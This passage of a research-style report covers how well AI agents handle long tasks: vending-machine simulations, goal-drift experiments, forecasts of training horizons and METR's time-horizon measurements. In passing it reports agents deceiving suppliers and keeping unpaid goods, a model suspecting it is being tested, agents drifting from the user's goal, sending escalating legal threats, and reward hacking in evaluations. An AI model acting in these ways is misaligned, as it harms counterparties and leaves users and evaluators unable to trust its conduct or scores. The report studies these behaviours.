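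In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided to close the business. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When prompted further, it insisted that the business was dead, and later that it was "metaphysically impossible". Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly convinced that a supplier had kept its money, sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent began describing its actions in words instead of calling the tools, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did. It announced that the business had failed and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, then reread an old email, noticed the date, and started selling.

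Backlund and Petersson found that these breakdowns did not coincide with the agent's memory filling up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and Claude 3.5 Haiku an average of 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000.

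This rules out the simple explanation that agents fail because their input has grown too long. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because an agent keeps losing old material after its window fills and might fail weeks later as a result. But the typical breakdown looks like misreading rather than forgetting. An agent that takes 50 days to fill its window can still see a delivery email from a few days ago. It misread the email and then, perhaps through self-conditioning, continued in the tone of its own alarmed messages. The notes did not help much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never reread any of them.

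### Scores on the newer version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a vending machine business for a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

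These agents start with the same $500 as their predecessors, and the best now keep a business growing for a year despite deliberate obstacles. They could still earn far more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

The balance is a poor measure of memory alone, because it also depends on pricing, haggling and honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, arguably did badly because it remembered too much. It came only twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The agent recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper and kept suspecting that it was in a test. When a supplier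 went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices.

### Goal drift

An agent can have all the facts it needs and still gradually stop pursuing the goal its user set, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for it with a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit, while news and messages from simulated colleagues favoured another, such as reducing emissions. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree. This seemed to happen partly because agents became more likely to copy patterns in their context as it grew longer.

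In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift as roughly the share of the fund's money in stocks that served the wrong goal. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted badly, while all the newer models stayed at or close to zero.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over for ten more, with the whole history in its context window. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly carried on in the wrong direction. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it fully.

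In a harder version, the agent had to reduce emissions past a threshold and then switch to maximising profit. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the longest first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green ones they had inherited. They had identified the right goal, and the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. When Menon and colleagues removed the instruction about existing holdings from the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini drifted too, so some apparent drift may be a reasonable reading of an unclear request.

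The takeover is artificial, but long jobs often involve similar handoffs. Every session in Anthropic's first harness continues the work of an earlier one, and a cheap model may do the routine part of a job before a stronger model takes over. A harness that passes on only checked facts and the original request should reduce the risk, though these experiments did not test one. The results are also hard to generalise. Inheriting another agent's history had noticeably different effects in a second simulation, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room, and none of the models was newer than 2025.

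### Keeping notes without learning from them

Newman's objection is now much weaker for software. Agents build programs over several hours using little more than text files, Git and automatic summaries, the sort of workaround he expected to be too rigid. He was right that models would need training to use such tools well, but the training has been easier than he feared. Programming suits this method unusually well, though, because most of what an agent needs to remember is already in the code, and it can run tests to check whether its notes are true.

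The objection is stronger as a claim about learning on the job. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan and a choice of 1,372 products. The agents had full sales records and a notebook that remained available after every compaction. Nobody told them what customers wanted, so they had to find out from experience.

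All 15 runs made money, and none collapsed as Vending-Bench runs had in 2025. But a fixed set of stock-control rules, with no language model, finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat this in all three of its runs, averaging 309,000. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their runs beat the rules.

In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly towards the end than near the beginning. This does not prove that the agents failed to learn, because conditions had changed by then, but individual cases also suggest it. On day 163, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three left. It read the error message and sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way. A Kimi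 K3 agent ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when the warehouse already held 2,158.

A person would probably have learned from the first rejection to check the stock before planning deliveries. The GLM agent could have had that rule in its notebook on day 168, but only if it had recognised on day 163 that the lesson was worth keeping. Newman had foreseen this difficulty too. The way a novelist organises their notes in the first month may affect whether the ending works two years later, and he did not see how to train a network when the results of its choices take so long to appear.

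## Whether long tasks must be learned from long training

The horizon-length hypothesis generalises Newman's worry about slow results. It holds that the longer a task takes to give feedback, the more training an AI needs to become good at it. The 2023 debate Habryka published contrasts balancing a broom on one end, which gives feedback in under a second, with running a company, where feedback takes months or years.

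### How the hypothesis entered forecasts

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the term to a report by Ajeya Cotra, the earliest discussion of horizons that its authors know of. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. The estimate multiplied three numbers:

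- the computing the model does per second of experience
- the effective horizon length, which is the number of seconds of experience in one useful data point
- the number of data points the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters

The effective horizon length is the average amount of data the model must process to determine whether a small change has made it better or worse. Because the formula multiplies by this length, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much computing.

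Cotra estimated the cost of training a fairly small model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. A person needs several hours to play a new game well, so she assumed a horizon of one hour. Training would have taken 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and cost $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same formula gives about $56,000.

A transformative model would be far larger, and Cotra called its horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered three ranges:

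| Horizon | Median length | Median number of operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

The other 35% went to estimates made in different ways and to the chance that all of them were too low.

Cotra considered a horizon of a year, even for a program that learns from text, because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Existing training methods were nowhere near that. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had practised for the equivalent of 7,000 years, while professional players train for a few. People probably owe their efficiency to evolution, which tested each change over a generation lasting months or years. Training a model to learn as well as people do might require similarly long tests.

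She also listed reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can immediately reward behaviour whose benefits come later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can apply them to longer numbers than it practised on. The part of a skill that spans a long time may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

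The answer depended heavily on how training was divided between short and long skills. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### Rating an AI by the length of task

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, turned the same intuition into a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. The time limit applies only to the experts.

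A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI at diagnosing patients or sitting exams. A one-day AGI would develop new apps and negotiate business deals, and a one-month AGI would found companies and write operating systems. Ngo thought the systems of the time were one-second AGIs and nearly one-minute AGIs. His standard is much stricter than METR's time horizon, which requires an agent to succeed half the time on one particular set of tasks.

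Ngo expected *t* to grow gradually. He thought staying coherent over time was very difficult, even for people, and that longer attempts take a model further from the situations it was trained on. He also cited Cotra's point about computing, and added that long attempts take more real time, so developers can collect fewer of them.

### What one result can teach

The case for long training rests on three premises:

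- An AI becomes good at long tasks only by practising long tasks.
- Such practice is slow and scarce.
- A single pass or fail at the end of a long attempt teaches very little.

Suppose an agent works for eight hours, takes 1,000 steps, and then learns only whether it passed. The result contains at most one bit of information. If the agent passes 1% of such tasks, the result contains only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. In the same time, a person reading 250 words a minute would read 120,000 words. A model trained on that text gets the correct answer for each word it predicts.

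In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If it makes eight attempts of eight hours each and passes 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of cases. Every attempt then has the same score, so the model learns nothing from 64 hours of work. If it passes half the time, all eight attempts get the same score in fewer than 1% of cases.

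Even when some attempts succeed and others fail, the results do not show which actions mattered. Suppose the agent finds the real fault in a program at step 600, repairs it, and then deletes an important file at step 990. The simplest training method penalises all 1,000 steps equally, including the repair. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which actions caused a result. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* attributes the difficulty of training agents to two root causes, penalties for correct early actions and the scarcity of successful attempts.

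The unfair penalties average out over enough attempts, because good repairs turn up more often in successful runs, but the number needed can be very large. If one early choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, it takes about 20,000 attempts with each option before the difference is twice the random noise. At eight hours an attempt, those 40,000 attempts take over 36 years of agent time. Training adjusts many choices at once, so it does not need a separate set of attempts for each one, but the noise remains. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that the same action can lead to different final results in different runs, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

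### Kokotajlo's "cherry on top"

Daniel Kokotajlo used Cotra's model as the starting point for his forecasts, but he rejected the premise that most of the training had to be on long tasks. In the debate, he called the long tasks a "cherry on top". He suggested that a model might train on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, and then need at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) each.

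If each short example is one second of experience, the short examples and the long tasks each add up to 100 trillion seconds. Adding the long tasks would then only double the total, and the average horizon would be two seconds, compared with 8.8 hours in Cotra's medium range. In a comment on Ngo's post, Kokotajlo estimated the required computing at something like 10^29 operations, and thought that people who expected a lot of long training, including Cotra, would say 10^36. The long tasks in his estimate still came to about three million years of experience, which he offered as an upper limit.

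Kokotajlo expected that an AI that had become really good at all tasks of about half an hour would need only a bit more scaling and tuning to handle much longer ones. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a later defence of a forecast he worked on, supports this view by arguing that long tasks depend mainly on making and revising plans, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes, skills that people use repeatedly at every scale. An agent that can use these skills well for a day may already have most of what it needs to work for a week.

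By November 2023, Cotra largely agreed. She told Kokotajlo that language models trained on short tasks, "plus tinkering", now looked like the default rather than one of several possibilities, and that this was the biggest change in her forecast. She had expected long training mainly because she thought models would need to learn very new things efficiently. That seemed less important once she focused on how soon AI could speed up AI research, where developers could train a model directly on the work. She still thought that models were bad at learning from information in their context window, and that making up for this would take larger models or more tinkering than Kokotajlo expected.

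### From single answers to whole runs

Developers have since followed a plan much like Kokotajlo's, training models first on text and then with reinforcement learning. A program can check the answers to mathematics questions and coding exercises, so a model can make a great many attempts without anyone grading them by hand.

To train an agent in the same way, developers have a program score the result of a whole run of the agent loop instead of a single answer. The agent needs realistic environments to practise in, and researchers outside the large companies had few. No open-source framework could train agents from scratch in varied, realistic settings, so *AgentGym-RL* offered researchers a shared one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that most earlier studies had used short question-answering tasks, mathematics or simplified text simulations.

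Long runs also bring practical difficulties. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, some attempts run out of context before the agent gives an answer, so the model gets no feedback from them. To address this, the paper allows more context and keeps only the most recent search results in full. It also gives the agent a small bonus for using its tools more, but only when the answer earns some reward, so that pointless searching is not rewarded.

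### What transfers from short tasks to long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested transfer by joining school mathematics problems into chains. In one example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much and, after some gifts, is $5 short. James then writes a letter of five pages, the same number, to each of two friends twice a week, or 1,040 pages a year. The model had to solve every problem in the chain, but training checked only the final number.

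They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, in four ways with the same amount of computing, and measured the percentage of new chains it solved.

| Training | One problem | Chains of 2 | Chains of 3 | Chains of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| All lengths, mixed at random | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
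| All lengths, shortest first | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems hardly helped the model solve chains of problems, so some training on longer tasks seems necessary. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of earlier results.

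Training only on full-length chains also failed, because the model solved so few chains of five that it had almost nothing to learn from. It improved most when the chains grew gradually, since each stage prepared it for the next. After training on chains of up to three, it solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7%. The full course of training also raised its score on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition, from 5.1% to 10.5%. These scores are low, and the problems involved no tools, so the experiment supports Kokotajlo's general idea better than it supports his figures.

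The order of training matters because success on a long task can be very rare until the model has learned most of the steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If it has already mastered the first 19 steps, about half its attempts will succeed, so it can learn the twentieth quickly. In a simplified mathematical setting, Motwani and colleagues proved that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with task length if all training is at full length, but only in proportion to task length if training adds one step at a time. The proof assumes that the model does not forget the earlier steps.

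*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion for agents. Making tasks longer was enough by itself to make training severely unstable, and shortening them fixed this. Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer versions.

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) show how such transfer can fail. They trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on correct examples of four-step jobs, such as sorting and filtering tables. It then completed all 20 new four-step jobs, 5 of 20 eight-step jobs and no 16-step jobs. In longer jobs, the model also sees more tables left over from earlier steps. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step, the same model completed 18 of the 20 longest jobs.

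The model could therefore carry out 16 steps, but probably could not pick out the relevant information from a fuller screen. Hiding the other tables also hinted at what to do next, so the improvement may not have come only from reducing clutter. Training on long jobs did not guarantee success either. Models trained on 16-step jobs with the extra tables hidden completed all 50 new jobs of that kind, but none of the same jobs when the tables were visible.

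This fits an argument by Wang and colleagues, who attribute failures on long tasks to states that differ more and more from those an agent met earlier. They doubt that larger models or training on longer runs will fix the root causes. However, their evidence comes from testing finished models, and experiments that varied the training are more encouraging. When Nie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 16-step jobs with everything visible, it completed 17 of 20.

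### What long practice costs

Several teams now lengthen the training tasks as the model improves. *KLong* (2026) first trains its model to imitate thousands of long runs by a stronger model, cut into overlapping pieces. It then uses reinforcement learning in stages, each with a longer time limit. The long runs come from an automated system that collects research papers and writes criteria for grading attempts at the work they describe.

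*Long-MDR* (2026) compares two limits on tool use when training agents to do online research. A model allowed 75 rounds of tool use from the start did about as well early on as one limited to 25, but got worse with further training. Most of the extra rounds had only prolonged failing attempts. *Long-MDR* therefore starts with a small limit and raises it to 75 as the model learns to search.

The best limit on rounds depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed limit of 50 rounds helped on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a test of using software tools. A method that adjusted the limit during training did best on both. At the point where the standard method used the most tokens per training step, this method used 25% fewer.

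Developers can also collect more informative feedback. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which feedback on every step of a math solution worked much better than feedback on the final answer, but required 800,000 human labels. Few developers could afford that many labels for every kind of agent task. Cheaper methods include rewarding an agent for reaching milestones and scoring segments of a run instead of single actions.

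More computing during training can partly replace long examples. Motwani and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but used more short chains and fewer long ones. When the shift toward short chains was mild, the model did as well as before but needed more training tokens.

### How much long practice agents needed

The premises that a single result teaches little and that long practice is scarce have both held up well. Most of the methods above exist to get around one of these problems. The premise that long tasks require long practice is true only in a weak form. Some practice beyond single steps helps a great deal, but it can be shorter than the final task, and models can learn from far less of it than Cotra's longer horizons implied.

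The strong form was far off for software, where agents in 2026 often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day. Under Cotra's formula, with the values from the video-game example, a model with a trillion parameters would need nearly seven trillion data points. If each were an eight-hour attempt, training would take about six billion years of experience, which no company can have provided. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated how fast the computing available for training would grow, but faster growth cannot explain a gap this large.

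This leaves the question open for the kind of model Cotra had in mind, which would learn new skills on the job as efficiently as a person. Agents in Shi and colleagues' vending experiments kept repeating mistakes they had already corrected, so AI agents may still lack this ability.

Some long tasks may also have no useful short version. One reader of Ngo's post had spent a month or two working out the best design for a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. The reader expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, although that would also take a person a month, but thought the lidar work would need new algorithms. Motwani and colleagues could build their chains from short problems that the model already solved 83% of the time, whereas the lidar designer had to invent the concepts before anyone could have written short problems for that task.

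## How long a task agents can finish

All the reasons for doubt imply that agents will do worse as tasks get longer. METR has produced the main measurements of how long a task agents can finish. Its estimates rose from tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, for GPT-4 in 2023, to tasks that take about a working week, in November 2026. These estimates apply to software tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI and Google have reported much weaker results on work their own staff give to agents.

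### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, in 79 families of similar ones. They range from looking up a fact to training a small machine-learning model.
2. METR times skilled people on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A typical task gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
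3. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without properly doing the task, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. METR finds where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These points are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons.

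Because the curve uses the logarithm, going from ten minutes to twenty counts for as much as going from ten hours to twenty. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, the formula is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *a* reflects the agent's ability and *b* reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so each doubling of a task's length divides those odds by the same factor.

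Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, with these results:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, so the curve passes exactly through all five points. The agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve, so METR chooses the values of *a* and *b* that fit them best.

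An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon of one hour does not mean an even chance at every one-hour task. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is common. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs at a given task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

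### From four minutes to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its task set, as *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

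| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | 95% confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

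The revision made recent progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the measured pace depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

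METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a smaller effect overall but noticeably changed the estimates for some models. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while GPT-4o's fell from nine minutes to six.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To measure the 50% point precisely, METR needs many tasks that a model fails, and it was running out of them. Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that take humans more than eight hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24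 hours, but by March the guess was over 100 hours.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

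At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months. The pace fits METR's own recent estimates, since it would take the best models from 12 hours to 40 in a little over six months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

A separate set of machine-learning problems gives a similar rate of growth. *WeirdML time horizons* gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 24 minutes in June 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 38 hours, a doubling every 4.8 months. Its author could not afford to pay people to do the tasks and had language models estimate the human times, so the absolute figures deserve little trust. They are roughly three to seven times METR's figures for the same models, but the growth rates are closer, as METR's figures imply a doubling about every 4.2 months.

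Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. METR has found that horizons are growing exponentially in several other fields too, but their lengths are very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

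It is also less clear what a task's "length" means when horizons reach weeks. Cotra points out that several people could hardly share a one-hour debugging job, because the right next action depends on everything that came before. But a team can finish a month-long project sooner than one person would by writing a design and dividing up the work. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

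Cotra doubts that this will fully work. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without seeing the whole. But agents are cheap to run and patient, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need, which would separate projects that are hard to divide from those that are merely big.

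### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also tested models on work that a program cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to mark. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

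The models have improved at designing evaluations. According to the same summary, METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the summary's report that none of the evaluations was useful, and Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. Even if the newer rating is right, models that can finish a week of programming are only just acceptable at a job that METR's researchers do routinely.

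It is unclear how fast this is changing. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A program can score a thousand runs of a coding task overnight, but a skilled person has to judge each result on a hard-to-verify task, which takes time, and different people may judge the same result differently.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.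 They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

### Uncertain human times

METR's chart is one of the most widely shared in AI, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often use it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. That is a large claim to base on the chart, because METR knows little about how long its longest tasks take people. In version 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

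The measured times may be too short or too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR uses only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. If the people who would have needed longest tend to give up, the average leaves out their times. But METR's testers are new to each project, which makes tasks look longer.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same margin applies to the newer tasks, a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere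 from about 17 to 92 hours.

But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all half what they should be, every model's horizon is also half what it should be, and the ratio between old and new models' horizons stays the same. An error affects the doubling time only if it differs proportionally between long and short tasks.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced an error of this kind by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to test this. If METR did so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than it recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than its chart shows.

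### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly changed for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose about as steadily as METR assumes. Their version also predicted results not used in fitting better than METR's did.

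On this evidence, a model needs only a small improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps are tenfold. This mainly affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024, because METR put GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the flat stretch, at about four and six minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by early 2025, so the objection casts little doubt on the growth since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

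*BRIDGE* (2026) found that a straight-line fit on the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in task difficulty. A line can fit that well overall and still miss a flat stretch, so the two results are compatible.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader objection that no existing measure of AI has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so nobody can say whether AI capability is "improving exponentially". This seems right about capability in general. But someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-day job only needs to know whether it can do two-day jobs, not whether the step from one day to two was as large as the step from two hours to four.

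### What a 50% chance of success is worth

An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but it is much less useful if checking its work takes a day. Horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. The agent in the worked example has a 50% horizon of one hour, but on the same curve its 90% horizon is under seven minutes and its 99% horizon is 36 seconds.

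METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same rate. If so, requiring high reliability delays useful agents but does not rule them out. Horizons at 80% are about a fifth as long as those at 50%, so requiring 80% reliability means a delay of 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the latest pace. The delay for 99% could be several times longer.

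Another way to measure reliability is to require an agent to succeed at the same task several times. Zhao describes an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was, averaged over models, about 2.3 times shorter than the horizon for a single success.

This drop is smaller than it would be if every task of a given length were equally hard and each run were independent. An agent would then need an 84% success rate per run to have an even chance of succeeding on all four runs. In the worked example, the agent reaches that rate only on tasks less than a fifth as long. The actual drop is smaller because agents tend to succeed at a given task every time or fail every time, which makes them more consistent than a 50% success rate suggests. It also means that rerunning a failed task often won't help. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 had mixed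 results on only a third, so retries could have helped only with those.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

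Figures OpenAI published two months later show that such a system is far from dependable. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Watching a training run can take hours without being difficult, because most of the time nothing happens. Inference code has to be correct, run fast and fit into a large existing system.

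Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

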